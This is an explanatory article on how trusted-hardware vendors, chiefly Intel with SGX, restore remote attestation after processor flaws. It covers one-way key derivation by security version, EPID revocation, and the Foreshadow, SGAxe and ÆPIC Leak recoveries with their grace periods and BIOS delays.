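# TCB recovery and mass re-attestation after trusted-hardware vulnerabilities

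## Attestation, security versions and what a hardware flaw takes away

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system, and from the machine's owner. A processor with a TEE can also produce remote attestations, which are signed statements of a machine's hardware and software that a distant party can check. When someone finds a security flaw in the processor, these statements can no longer be trusted, because a machine under an attacker's control may be able to issue them too. Intel calls the process of restoring that trust TCB recovery. TCB stands for trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. In a recovery, the manufacturer fixes the flaw, owners install the fix, and the machines get new keys and attest again.

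Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced with its sixth-generation Core processors, is a convenient TEE to learn from because both its designers and outside researchers have documented how its keys work. A protected program in SGX runs inside an "enclave". *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, explains that the design trusts the processor, its microcode (updatable low-level instructions inside the processor) and a few enclaves that Intel itself signs. It does not trust the operating system, the hypervisor that runs virtual machines, or the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, because an attacker may control any of them.

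Suppose a hospital wants to analyse encrypted patient records on a rented server, which needs the decryption key. The hospital has read and approved the analysis program's source code, but it cannot see whether the server is running that program, inside a real enclave, on a processor without known flaws. The hospital therefore sends the program without the key and releases the key only after the server has attested.

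*Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) describes the exchange. The hospital sends a challenge containing a random number, so that the server cannot replay an old answer. The enclave creates a new public-private key pair and puts the public key in its reply. The processor then writes a report containing a measurement of the enclave (a cryptographic hash of its code, data and layout), a hash of the reply, and the TCB version. A separate Intel enclave, the Quoting Enclave, checks that the report comes from the same machine and signs it with the attestation key. Intel calls the signed report a quote.

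The hospital checks the signature, compares the measurement with the one for the program it has read, and looks for its random number. If everything matches, it encrypts the secret with the enclave's public key and sends it. The server's owner relays all these messages but cannot read the secret.

The hospital is the relying party, the attestation term for whoever acts on the result. A regulator that requested attestations from AI chips would also be a relying party.

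### From the root secret to the signed report

Anyone can generate a key and sign a report with it, so the hospital relies on a chain of keys as evidence that this attestation key belongs to a genuine processor.

The chain starts with a root secret, a value that the manufacturer fixes permanently in the chip. *Trust is in the Keys of the Beholder* (Jackson, 2017) describes two root secrets in each SGX processor, both random 128-bit numbers stored in write-once fuses. Intel generates the first, the root provisioning key, in a guarded offline facility and keeps a copy. The second is the root seal key, from which the processor derives the keys that enclaves use to encrypt ("seal") data they store on disk for later use. Intel keeps no copy of the root seal key and states that it removes all traces of it from its systems after burning it into the fuses.

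An Intel-signed enclave derives a certification key from the root provisioning key. The manual for Intel's attestation library (Intel, 2025) specifies that the certification key is unique to the processor and its TCB version. Intel holds the same root provisioning key, so it can compute the matching public key and publish a certificate for it. Other programs on the server cannot derive the certification key. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, the documentation of a commercial SGX product, explains that the processor mixes the identity of the enclave's signer into the derivation, so an enclave signed by anyone else gets a different and useless key.

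The Quoting Enclave then generates the attestation key, and the certification key signs a statement confirming this. (The first version of SGX attestation used group signatures instead, which hide the identity of the signing chip.) The attestation key signs the report on the hospital's program. The chain runs back from the report to the attestation key, then to the certification key, and then to Intel's certificate.

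To check the quote, the hospital needs verification collateral, which consists of certificates, lists of revoked keys, and a table that marks each TCB version as acceptable or not. Intel signs this collateral, and the hospital can download and store it in advance. The hospital's software compares the quote with the collateral and returns a verdict. In Intel's library, verification fails outright if a signature is invalid or a key has been revoked. If the verdict is "out of date", the hospital may still decide to trust the machine.

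Even with cryptography, users must still trust the manufacturer. The hospital relies on Intel to guard its certificate-signing keys and its copy of every chip's root provisioning key, and to sign only enclaves that handle the certification key properly. Sharemind lists these assumptions for each link in the chain of trust.

### Security versions and one-way keys

Each updatable component of the TCB has a security version number (SVN), a counter that the manufacturer raises when a new release fixes a security flaw. Anati and colleagues point out that several releases with different features can share one SVN, so it is not a product version number. A real processor has a set of SVNs, but one is enough to follow the argument.

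The SVN in a server's report has to come with something that only the newer firmware could have. Otherwise, an attacker who controls a server with flawed firmware could write any number there.

In *TEE*, a talk on the importance of TCB updates, Intel engineer Anati (2016) gives the solution. For every new SVN, the processor makes new keys from the root secret with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Newer firmware can obtain the data-sealing keys of older versions, but older firmware cannot obtain the keys of newer ones.

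How does a chip arrange that, when it left the factory before anyone had written the newer firmware? By making the keys in reverse order. In Jackson's account the processor runs a loop early in its start-up. It applies the one-way function as many times as the current SVN falls short of the highest SVN the design allows. Take a toy processor with root secret R and one-way function F, whose counter can go up to 4. Its first three firmware versions receive these keys:

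- Version 3: K₃ = F(R)
- Version 2: K₂ = F(F(R)) = F(K₃)
- Version 1: K₁ = F(F(F(R))) = F(K₂)

Firmware gets the key for its own version and never sees R. (In SGX, sealing and attestation start from different root secrets. The toy uses one for both.)

The hospital's server begins on version 1 and seals data under K₁. Researchers discover a flaw that lets an attacker read K₁, and the manufacturer releases version 2. At the next start, the processor applies F twice instead of three times, and the new firmware receives K₂. The firmware still needs the old data, so it computes F(K₂), which is K₁, and decrypts it. An attacker who has K₁ would have to run F backwards to find K₂.

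The manufacturer has its own copy of R, so it can compute K₂, derive the version 2 certification key from it, and issue a certificate for the public half. The hospital now accepts only quotes that lead back to a version 2 certificate. The patched server proves that it is patched by using a key that no version 1 firmware could have computed. Without that key, neither an unpatched server nor the attacker can produce an acceptable quote, whatever SVN they write in their reports.

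If a flaw is found in version 2 a year later and K₂ leaks, K₁ is compromised too. K₃ remains safe, so releasing version 3 gives the platform a key the attacker does not have.

| The attacker knows | Keys within reach | Can the attacker pass as version 3? |
|---|---|---|
| K₁ | K₁ | No |
| K₂ | K₁, K₂ | No |
| K₃ | K₁, K₂, K₃ | Yes, until version 4 |
| R | Every key, past and future | Yes, and as any later version |

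The scheme fails in the case shown in the last row. Someone who knows R can run the same loop as the processor and stop at any step, so they can compute the key even for a firmware version that the manufacturer has not yet written. A further update does not help, because it only changes the number of steps from R, and R itself is burned into fuses. The design therefore exposes R as little as possible. Jackson notes that only derivatives of the root provisioning key leave the chip or Intel's key facility, so a leaked derivative does not reveal the root.

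Version-bound keys have two limits even while R stays secret. First, a signature under K₂ shows that the server runs version 2, but not that version 2 is secure. After an attacker finds a new flaw, a compromised server passes every check until the manufacturer fixes the flaw. Second, version-bound keys do not stop anyone from running old firmware. An owner can reinstall version 1, and the chip will start and attest as version 1.

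Some designs block firmware downgrades. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* covers Caliptra, a security block that designers build into larger chips. It describes a minimum SVN stored in fuses, and the chip will not load firmware below that minimum, even if the firmware is correctly signed. A remote relying party cannot read the fuses, so it still needs keys bound to the firmware version. AMD's server processors also bind keys to firmware versions.

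### Three classes of failure

How far up the chain a flaw reaches determines both what it takes away and what kind of repair is possible.

Class A covers flaws that firmware can fix while the root secret is intact. Nobody can alter circuitry in the field, but as Anati remarks, a firmware update can get around many hardware bugs. Class A also covers cases where attackers extracted attestation keys from large numbers of machines before the fix arrived, because those keys belong to the old version and become worthless once verifiers stop accepting it. In SGX, according to Intel, the attestation key changes whenever the SVN of the processor, the Quoting Enclave or the certifying enclave changes. Every machine has to update, even those no attacker has touched, because a verifier cannot distinguish an honest unpatched machine from a compromised one.

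In class B, keys have leaked from particular devices, and raising the security version is not enough, usually because an attacker with physical access to the machine could extract the new keys in the same way. The manufacturer must instead revoke the leaked keys by putting their certificates on a list, so that up-to-date verifiers reject whatever those keys sign. This works only if the manufacturer knows which keys have leaked and verifiers fetch the current list. The TEE.fail attack of 2025 included a bot that issued forged attestations with a genuine SGX key. Intel updated its revocation lists after the attack, but the sample verification tool that came with the bot used an older, stored copy of the list and still accepted the forgeries.

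Class C is the compromise of a root secret or of one of the vendor's signing keys. If a root secret leaks from one chip, that chip can never be trusted again. Root secrets differ from chip to chip, so other chips need not be affected. But a single theft of Intel's store of root provisioning keys would affect every chip at once, as would the theft of certain signing keys. With the key that signs Intel's certificates, a thief could certify processors that do not exist. With the key that signs Intel's own enclaves, a thief could write an enclave that extracts the certification key from any SGX machine it runs on. None of these thefts is a processor flaw, and new microcode would not repair the damage.

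The closest public case to class C concerns a family of old, cheap Intel processors. In August 2024 Mark Ermolov, of the Russian security company Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted the root provisioning key of one such chip and that its root seal key was also compromised. The chip was a Celeron that Intel had discontinued several years earlier, according to heise's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, and Ermolov had physical access to it. Intel (2024) replied that the test systems lacked current mitigations and a write protection that manufacturers should switch on before sale. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* pointed out that Ermolov had read only encrypted values, because the fuses hold the root secrets encrypted under a "Global Wrapping Key" embedded in the processor's circuitry.

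On March 31, 2026, a researcher from the same company posted that he had extracted the Global Wrapping Key from a Gemini Lake chip, one of the affected family. Intel (2026) judged that the work extended research it had already addressed, and changed its attestation service's data for the platform to refer to an updated security advisory. If both claims hold, the two extractions together reveal a root secret unencrypted. The practical harm is probably small, since data centres do not run on Gemini Lake. On the affected chips, though, updating the firmware would not stop an attacker who had that secret.

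### The steps of a recovery

A full recovery, which class A allows, has seven steps. Intel's procedure for SGX and TDX (its newer TEE for whole virtual machines) illustrates each step.

1. Fix. The manufacturer writes new microcode, other firmware or a new version of one of its own enclaves, and raises the SVN of that component.
2. Distribution. The fix has to reach the machines. SGX assumes a hostile operating system, so Intel has relied on motherboard vendors to deliver microcode inside BIOS updates. A bad BIOS update can damage the board, and van Schaik and colleagues report that each vendor must therefore vet the update for each separate product.
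3. Restart. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* distinguishes several cases. Some fixes need a new BIOS and some a full power-off. Others can load into a running system, provided that the operating system supports it and, for SGX, that the operator first shuts down every enclave.
4. New keys. The processor derives the keys for its new SVN, the machine obtains a new attestation key, and the manufacturer issues certificates for the new version.
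5. New collateral. The manufacturer adds the new version to its signed table as "up to date" and changes the entry for the old one to "out of date". In the procedure that Intel charts, this table appears on the day the company discloses the flaw.
6. Enforcement. Verifiers begin to judge quotes by the new table and stop accepting the old version.
7. Re-attestation. Every machine attests again, and relying parties drop whatever trust they had placed in its earlier attestations.

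The manufacturer controls the first and fifth steps, and the fourth depends on both the manufacturer and the machines. The other steps depend on board makers, data-centre operators and relying parties, who work at different speeds. The table can change overnight, but as Intel observes, a cloud company needs time to patch its whole fleet, and its customers may need more time to patch their own software.

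After disclosure, machines without the fix still pass attestation for a grace period. Intel says immediate enforcement could deny service to a large share of a relying party's users. Its attestation service provides the new collateral immediately to verifiers that request it, and makes it the default only later. Relying parties can also set their own terms. One of Intel's published sample policies accepts an out-of-date machine until seven months after the date of its TCB level.

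A grace period helps both honest operators and attackers. With the toy processor, a hospital that still accepts version 1 accepts anyone who holds K₁. By then the manufacturer has disclosed the flaw, so more people know where to look. A short grace period cuts off honest machines that have not yet updated, a long one keeps leaked keys useful, and no length avoids both problems.

Re-attestation is easy to overlook because nothing visibly breaks without it. Anati and colleagues note that many services attest only rarely, for instance at enrolment, and give the enclave a communication key for all later connections. If the hospital works this way, a server that attested on version 1 can keep receiving records long after verifiers have stopped accepting version 1, because nobody asks it for a new quote. To stop this, the hospital has to cancel the key and repeat the attestation, starting from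 the challenge.

The hospital also has to replace the secrets it sent before the fix. An attacker who read the decryption key through the flaw can still open any records that the key protects. For data such as login credentials, Anati and colleagues suggest sealing under a key tied to one exact build of the enclave. The updated program then cannot read the old credentials, and the service provider revokes them and issues new ones. Patient records cannot be replaced this way. The hospital can encrypt them again under a new key, but it cannot take back a copy that someone has already read.

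## Foreshadow and SGAxe: attestation keys extracted and replaced, 2018 to 2020

On January 3, 2018, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium told Intel that they could read the memory of SGX enclaves from outside. On January 23, a second team, from the Technion in Israel, the University of Michigan, the University of Adelaide and the Australian research agency CSIRO, reported the same flaw, which it had found independently. The two teams then worked together. *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) reported that they had also extracted the private keys that SGX machines use to sign attestations. Intel had to carry out a TCB recovery.

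Foreshadow belongs to the same family as Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that became public on the day of the first report. To save time, a processor works ahead on instructions before it has finished checking that the program may run them. If the check fails, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its caches, from which an attacker can infer the forbidden data. Meltdown did not work against enclaves. In February and March 2018, while Intel and the researchers were keeping Foreshadow secret, a news site and a company that sells SGX software assured readers that enclaves were protected. Van Bulck and colleagues included both statements in their presentation of the attack that August.

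### Seven months of secrecy

Intel found that the flaw, which it named L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), went well beyond SGX. It lay in how the processor handles its L1 data cache, a small memory in each core that holds the data the core is likely to need next. The flaw might also let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory, or let a rented virtual machine read memory belonging to the hypervisor or to other customers on the same computer. *Foreshadow-NG* (Weisse, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) analysed these two variants. The SGX variant affected sixth- to eighth-generation Core processors and two families of Xeon E3 server processors, according to Intel's *Q3 2018 Speculative Execution Side Channel Update* (2018).

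Intel and the researchers disclosed Foreshadow on August 14, 2018, a little over seven months after the first report. Intel had already shipped part of the fix, a microcode update, earlier that year under a different security advisory, without saying what it was for. Owners who installed it promptly had the update before the flaw became public, but those who delayed had no way of knowing that their attestation keys were at risk.

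The virtual-machine variant threatened cloud companies most, because they run different customers' virtual machines on the same processor. Intel's *Resources and Response to Side Channel L1 Terminal Fault* (2018) outlines the preparations. Intel and other companies learned of the SGX variant in January. They developed and tested firmware, operating-system and virtualisation updates together under the embargo. Intel released the microcode to its customers and partners before disclosure, so cloud companies could install it in advance.

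Cloud hosts needed a hypervisor change as well as the new microcode. Weisse and colleagues explain that the hypervisor has to empty the L1 cache each time it hands the processor to a customer's virtual machine. Updated hypervisors became generally available starting on August 14. Cloud companies inside the embargo could have been running the change by then, but those outside it first got the update the day the paper became available to attackers. Intel did not say how many cloud hosts were ready. It advised operators who could not vouch for every virtual machine on a host to consider further steps, and it measured slowdowns in some workloads when those steps were applied.

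### Forging a genuine machine

Foreshadow needed no physical access. The basic version ran as an ordinary program without administrator rights, so another customer on a shared machine could have used it. An attacker who also controlled the operating system could copy an enclave's entire memory, even when the enclave was not running. *SgxPectre Attacks*, published in February 2018, had already extracted sealing and attestation keys from Intel's Quoting Enclave. That attack relied on certain patterns in the enclave's code, which developers could in principle remove, whereas Foreshadow worked even if the code was flawless.

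*Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers used this ability to read memory to attack attestation. They read the sealing key of the Quoting Enclave, the Intel program that signs quotes. That enclave keeps the machine's attestation key on disk, encrypted under the sealing key, so they could now decrypt it. They used the attestation key to sign quotes for enclaves that did not exist, and the Intel Attestation Service, the web service that relying parties used to check quotes, approved them.

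An attacker with an extracted attestation key can deceive the hospital from the previous section. When the hospital sends its challenge to the server, the attacker answers with a quote that contains the measurement of the approved program, the correct random number and the attacker's own public key. Every check succeeds, although no enclave has run, and the hospital encrypts the decryption key for the patient records with the attacker's public key. The attacker could also send back invented results, and the hospital would believe that its own program had computed them.

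SGX attestation depends on the Quoting Enclave keeping its keys secret, though SGX's designers had treated secrecy and attestation as separate guarantees. Van Bulck and colleagues call the design brittle because of this dependence and advise designers of future TEEs to avoid single points of failure.

### EPID: one key that could be anyone's

The number of machines that one stolen key puts in doubt depends on the signature scheme. Intel's first SGX attestation scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), is a group signature scheme designed to hide which chip signed a quote. As issuer, Intel creates a group with a single public key and gives each member chip its own private key. A verifier with the group's public key can check that some member signed a message but cannot tell which one.

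Brickell and Li designed the original scheme at Intel, and *Enhanced Privacy ID* (2007) illustrates it with a driving licence. A restaurant could check that a guest's licence is valid and that the guest is old enough to drink, but it could not tell from the licence whether the guest had been there before. The same protection makes sense for a home computer, whose owner may not want every online service to recognise the chip.

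The mechanism is fairly simple in outline. A chip's private key contains a secret number f, and each signature includes two numbers, B and K, where

K = B^f

The arithmetic uses a mathematical group in which it is infeasible to compute f from B and K. For each anonymous signature, the chip picks a new random B, which also changes K, so an observer cannot tell whether two signatures came from the same f. The rest of the signature proves, without revealing f, that the signer holds a key that Intel issued to a chip in the attestation group.

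An attacker who steals one f can sign quotes for a thousand fake enclaves, and to a verifier they look like quotes from a thousand honest chips. Each quote includes the signer's group number, and a key from one group cannot sign for another, so Van Bulck and colleagues slightly overstate the danger when they conclude that a single leaked key puts the trustworthiness of the whole SGX ecosystem in jeopardy. But a relying party that accepts any up-to-date SGX machine accepts the attacker's group too. If it suspected that group, it could only reject the whole group, including the honest chips.

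Relying parties could also choose a less private mode, which Intel's documentation for the attestation service calls "linkable" signatures. In this mode, a chip uses the same B whenever it signs for the same service. K then stays the same too, so the pair works as a pseudonym. A service that saw a thousand supposed machines under one pseudonym would have good reason to suspect a stolen key, a sign it would miss if it had chosen full anonymity.

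### Three ways to revoke a group member

EPID allows the issuer to revoke by key, by signature or by group.

Revocation by key places no burden on uncompromised chips. The issuer publishes the stolen f on a list. For each signature, the verifier computes B^f with every f on the list and rejects the signature if any result equals K. This works only if the issuer knows f. Researchers may hand over a key they have extracted, but a thief who wants to use one will keep it private. In EPID's predecessor, Direct Anonymous Attestation, revocation by key was the only way to revoke a fully anonymous signer, and Brickell and Li developed EPID largely to remove that limit.

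They added revocation by signature. The issuer needs only one signature from the suspect chip, with its pair B′ and K′, and puts it on a list. Every chip that signs must then also prove that its own f does not satisfy K′ = B′^f, which the suspect chip cannot do. Each entry requires a separate proof, so a list of a thousand signatures adds a thousand proofs to every quote from an honest chip.

Intel's *In-Depth Explanation of Revocation* therefore tells issuers to keep the list short by leaving off signatures that a revoked key already covers. The list can still fill up with duplicates, because the signatures are anonymous and the issuer can't see that several came from one chip. If the proofs become too slow, the issuer may have to abandon the group and give its members keys in a new one.

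The third method is to revoke the group's public key. This removes every member at once, including the honest ones, and they cannot pass attestation until they join another group. Intel's document describes this as rare and lists reasons that include a critical vulnerability in the members and the theft of the issuer's private key.

After Foreshadow, the first two methods were of little use to Intel. Attackers could have extracted the key from any affected machine, and Intel did not know which machines had been attacked. It also had no suspicious signatures to work from, because a quote forged with a stolen key looks genuine. Moving all the affected machines to new groups was the only method that did not require Intel to know which keys had leaked.

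Intel's later attestation scheme uses a certificate for each processor. It lacks EPID's anonymity, but it lets Intel revoke one chip without slowing or excluding any other. Intel scheduled the closure of the EPID attestation service for April 2, 2025.

### The recovery of 2018

The new microcode emptied the L1 cache whenever the processor left an enclave, so no enclave data remained there for another program to read. It also raised the processor's SVN, so Intel could recognise a patched chip and issue it a new EPID key.

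Intel's *Remote Attestation Reports Security Vulnerabilities even when Latest Microcode is Installed* explains that SGX fixes need microcode that the BIOS loads early in start-up, so a machine that got the newest microcode from Linux could still fail attestation.

Shortly before the disclosure, a developer who signed as Dr. Greg wrote on Intel's support forum that none of his group's SGX machines had passed attestation since the previous week. Two of them were small computers made by Intel, with BIOS versions from May and June 2018. The first two entries in their processor SVN were 7, but the attestation service now required 8. An Intel support engineer replied that new BIOS versions for both computers were still in development or validation. Another user complained that a cloud customer in this position would have to wait for the cloud provider to update the BIOS.

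The updates arrived and the entries rose to 8, but the service still reported both machines as out of date because they were running the new firmware with their old EPID keys. To get a new key, a machine's SGX software had to contact Intel again, which a failed attestation was supposed to trigger. The attestation service returned a block of status data to the relying party, which forwarded it to the application on the machine, which passed it to Intel's software through a function call. Intel's sample program for Linux had that call commented out, so a developer who copied the sample could install every update and still fail attestation indefinitely.

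By the time the engineer suggested this, L1TF had been public for a day, and Dr. Greg wrote that the group's problems now made more sense. Intel had begun to enforce the new version before it disclosed the flaw. This helped security because stolen keys lost their "up to date" status before the attack became widely known, but it left owners who had installed every available BIOS failing attestation without any public explanation.

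Enforcement was also milder than it sounds, because the attestation service could return several verdicts, which left the relying party with different amounts of discretion.

| Verdict | Condition | Can the relying party still accept the quote? |
|---|---|---|
| OK | Valid signature, current TCB | Yes |
| Configuration needed | Valid signature, but a setting on the machine may need changing | It decides for itself |
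| Group out of date | Valid signature, old TCB | It decides for itself |
| Key or signature revoked | Intel has revoked the signing key | No |
| Group revoked | Intel has revoked the whole group | No |

Anjuna, an SGX software company, wrote after the disclosure that Intel had invalidated the old EPID group and the service no longer authorised it. However, the developers on the forum had received "group out of date", a status Intel defines as applying to machines it has not identified as compromised. An attacker with a key stolen from an old group would presumably have received the same status, along with confirmation that the signature was valid. The forgery would then have succeeded if the relying party accepted outdated machines. Some have done so as a matter of policy, including the film player PowerDVD, according to sgx.fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*.

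### Hyper-threading in the attestation

The microcode empties the L1 cache when an enclave stops, but this does not help if the attacker's program runs beside the enclave on the same core. Hyper-threading makes this possible by letting a core run two programs at the same time, both using the same L1 cache. Weisse and colleagues had attacked enclaves this way before the patch but had not managed to do so afterwards. They could not say whether a patched machine with hyper-threading was safe.

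Intel left hyper-threading available, but the patched processor includes the hyper-threading setting when it derives keys, so an enclave that sealed data with hyper-threading off cannot open it with hyper-threading on. The attestation also began to include the setting, and the relying party had to decide whether to trust machines with hyper-threading on, for which Intel's service returned "configuration needed".

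The message puzzled some owners. One of them, Arthur, had installed a September 2018 BIOS on his ThinkPad and asked in *SGX Attestation results in CONFIGURATION_NEEDED* whether the message meant that the microcode was insufficient. On another user's advice, he turned off hyper-threading, and the laptop passed. He warned that some computers lack this BIOS option and that turning off hyper-threading reduces performance. Weisse and colleagues point out that Intel advertised gains of up to 30% when it introduced hyper-threading, and they doubt that many ordinary users would give that up.

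A relying party thus could not decide from the version number alone which status to accept. Requiring "OK" would reject fully patched machines whose owners had left a standard feature enabled. If it also accepted "configuration needed", it relied on a defence that the flaw's discoverers could not confirm.

### SGAxe: the keys leak again

In January 2020 Intel disclosed another flaw that could leak data from the L1 cache, which it called L1D Eviction Sampling. One of the research teams that found the flaw called its attack CacheOut and showed that it could read an enclave's memory. In June, less than 22 months after the Foreshadow disclosure, the team published *SGAxe*. It extended CacheOut much as Foreshadow had extended L1TF, from enclave memory to sealed storage and then to the attestation keys.

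Vumetric's *Another month, another way to smash Intel's SGX security* (2020) reported that SGAxe took attestation keys from a fully patched Intel machine. Intel (2020) replied that SGAxe depended on CacheOut, which it had already mitigated with microcode distributed "out to the ecosystem". Both can be true, because a machine can have every update available to its owner and still lack microcode that Intel has already sent to the manufacturer.

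The Hacker News (2020) reported that Intel also announced a TCB recovery that would invalidate all previously signed attestation keys. As in 2018, these included the keys of machines nobody had attacked.

The order of events was worse in 2020 than in 2018. Intel had moved the attestation service to the new version before it disclosed Foreshadow, but the CacheOut flaw became public in January 2020, and Intel had still not invalidated the old keys in June. For more than four months, anyone who could turn the published attack against the Quoting Enclave could obtain a key that was still valid, as SGAxe did.

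The 2018 microcode addressed L1TF, and the replacement keys leaked through a different flaw, so SGAxe does not show that the first recovery failed. But the new keys sat in the same kind of enclave, on processors with similar flaws that had not yet been discovered. A risk analysis of SGX and other TEEs on defuse.ca treats CacheOut as a sign of how immature the understanding and repair of processor bugs still were. A relying party that accepted a freshly recovered machine in late 2018 could correctly conclude that L1TF no longer exposed the machine's key, but not that the key was safe from other flaws.

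### Does recovery restore trust?

The SGAxe researchers told users that Intel's recovery would return their systems to a secure state in which they could use remote attestation again. This is a fair description for new attestations if relying parties reject the old keys and no one has another way to read the new ones. It does not cover anything that happened before the recovery.

Suppose the hospital sent the decryption key to a server in March 2018. In August, the server's owner installs the new BIOS, obtains a new EPID key and passes attestation. This gives the hospital good evidence about the server in August, but not about March, when someone could have read the decryption key from the enclave or obtained it with a forged quote.

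The hospital probably can't find out whether this happened. Van Bulck and colleagues note that Foreshadow leaves no traces in typical log files, and an attacker who controls the operating system can edit the logs anyway. Intel said in August 2018 that it knew of no real-world use of L1TF. That is only mildly reassuring, because an attack that leaves no traces would produce few reports even if someone were using it. Two teams had also found the flaw independently and reported it within three weeks of each other, so it is quite possible that someone else had found it earlier and kept quiet.

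An attacker with a stolen sealing key could also decrypt an enclave's saved files, change them and seal them again, and SGX gave the enclave no way to detect the change. Patched firmware can still derive the old sealing keys, so altered files still open after the update. Anjuna advised its readers to reseal old data under keys available only to up-to-date enclaves, so that an attacker could not read it later by reinstalling the old microcode. But if a file was altered before the update, resealing it preserves the alteration and gives the file a valid new seal.

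The CERT Coordination Center's *Intel processors are vulnerable to a speculative execution side-channel attack* (2018) advised users to consider new keys for their SGX applications as well as for the TCB. Intel could arrange for new TCB keys, but application keys were left to each application's developers, who had to work out which secrets had passed through an enclave and which of those they could still replace.

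The hospital's records may also be safe because Foreshadow and SGAxe both required the attacker to run code on the machine. If the server's owner was honest and kept intruders and other customers off it, the secrets probably never leaked. But to rely on this, the hospital would have to trust the owner's word about the months before the fix, which it had used SGX to avoid.

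## ÆPIC Leak: months between disclosure and enforcement, 2022

ÆPIC Leak extracted attestation keys from SGX enclaves two years after SGAxe had done so. Intel published an advisory and new microcode on August 9, 2022, the day the attack became public, but its attestation service continued to accept machines without the fix. Intel planned to stop accepting them by March 7, 2023, almost seven months after disclosure.

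*ÆPIC Leak* (Borrello, Kogler and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that extracted encryption keys and SGX attestation keys within a few seconds. Foreshadow had inferred secrets from the traces a processor leaves when it works ahead. ÆPIC Leak exploited a simpler flaw in the processor's interrupt controller, the APIC, part of which returned leftover data, some of it from enclaves, to privileged software that read it. Existing defences against the Foreshadow family therefore did not help, as the researchers note on their ÆPIC Leak website. In the short term, they could suggest only turning off the affected interface or no longer relying on SGX.

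Intel's advisory for the flaw, *2022.2 IPU* (2022), rates its severity as medium, with a score of 6.0 out of 10. An attacker needs administrator rights, which on an ordinary computer already allow someone to read almost everything. SGX is supposed to protect enclaves even from administrators, so this requirement gives a relying party little reassurance.

The same recovery also had to address MMIO Stale Data, a group of flaws found by Intel's staff that could leak an enclave's sealing keys. Van Schaik and colleagues date the disclosure of both ÆPIC Leak and MMIO Stale Data to August 9, but Intel (2022) published its advisory on MMIO Stale Data on June 14, so attackers had known about those flaws for eight weeks longer.

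Most of the dates below come from sgx.fail, the website for the study by van Schaik and colleagues. The table includes Secret Network, a blockchain that relied on SGX, because the researchers used it to show what the delay made possible.

| Date | Event | Days after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| December 5, 2021 | Researchers report ÆPIC Leak to Intel in private | −247 |
| August 9, 2022 | ÆPIC Leak becomes public | 0 |
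| October 4, 2022 | Secret Network stops admitting new machines | 56 |
| November 2, 2022 | Secret Network readmits hardware without the flaw | 85 |
| November 29, 2022 | Intel begins enforcement for some platforms | 112 |
| January 2023 | Enforcement reaches popular servers and desktops | about 160 |
| March 7, 2023 | Intel's original deadline for enforcement | 210 |

Intel made the deadline earlier only after van Schaik and colleagues reported what they had done with a machine that still passed attestation. Intel could evidently have set an earlier date in the first place, at least for the platforms it moved to November.

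### One grace period for every relying party

Intel's attestation service gave all machines a fixed grace period, during which Intel vouched for machines that it knew to be vulnerable. Intel explains that under EPID a service could not tell whose machines it was dealing with and often had no control over them. Immediate enforcement might have shut out many of that service's customers.

Every EPID quote had to go through this one service, so every relying party got the same grace period. According to Intel, some software vendors wanted a longer period, some a shorter one and some none, while others wanted it to depend on the service they provided. Intel decided that it could not reasonably run several policies and chose a default that satisfied most vendors. In *SGX.Fail*, a talk on their study with van Schaik, Genkin and Garman complain that the single service put everyone "in the same boat".

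A relying party could easily be more lenient than Intel, but being stricter was much harder. After the grace period, it could still accept machines that the service marked "group out of date". During the grace period, however, the service returned the same verdict for machines with and without the fix. The quote did contain the number of the machine's EPID group, which corresponds to a processor type and microcode version, but Intel did not publish the list needed to look these up.

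Intel later let relying parties request the new verdicts early, in some cases from the day of disclosure. Its newer certificate-based scheme lets relying parties set their own grace periods.

Even after enforcement began, a fully patched machine did not get a plain "OK". Part of the fix for ÆPIC Leak was in the software kit that developers use to build enclaves, so Intel made "software hardening needed" the best available verdict. Intel's verification data cannot show whether a given enclave includes the new code. The hospital from the earlier sections would have to rebuild its analysis program with the new kit and accept only the new program's measurement.

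### Updates that made the verdict worse

In the same year, Intel postponed enforcement of an earlier batch of updates, IPU 2022.1, partly because of a fault in them. It had planned to enforce them from June 21 in the attestation service's test environment and from July 19 in the live one. Intel forum moderator Sahira_Intel announced a new target of no later than April 18, 2023, in *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date for recent microcode/software updates*. The notice cited feedback from partners and "functional sightings", Intel's term for faults that turn up in use.

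A second notice from the moderator, *Unexpected EPID-based Attestation response for some products*, describes such a fault. An SGX attestation includes the machine's hyper-threading setting, and a cautious relying party may require hyper-threading to be off. On ten types of processor, machines that had hyper-threading off and all the recommended updates installed could receive the verdict for machines with it on. Owners who had followed Intel's advice could therefore fail a check they would have passed before the update.

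As a temporary workaround, Sahira_Intel suggested going back to the previous SGX software, which gave the correct verdict but lacked the security fixes. Intel released corrected software in July and corrected microcode in November. Machines that had already received the wrong verdict also needed new EPID keys, and their owners had to email Intel for instructions.

If Intel had enforced this batch in July as planned, everyone would have had to install updates that gave some correctly configured machines the wrong status. A grace period gives the manufacturer time to find such faults, but in this case it also meant a possible nine-month delay for fixes that, according to Intel, did protect the machines.

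### How long board makers take

Intel could release microcode on the day of disclosure, but most SGX owners had to wait for their computer or motherboard maker to include it in a BIOS update. To measure this delay, Van Schaik and colleagues downloaded every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI. The manufacturers described their updates inconsistently, so the researchers wrote software to search the files for microcode. They found about 173,000 microcode updates, of which around 5,300 were the first fix on a particular device for one of six well-known SGX flaws. These flaws became public between May 2018 and November 2020 and included the one behind Foreshadow.

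HP was the fastest manufacturer, with half of its fixes available 25 days after disclosure. Lenovo was the slowest at 125 days, and the median across the six manufacturers was 52 days. Some product lines had the fix before the flaw became public, while others waited many months. Some of the delay came from Intel, which released the fix for L1D Eviction Sampling, the flaw behind CacheOut and SGAxe, about three months after acknowledging the problem.

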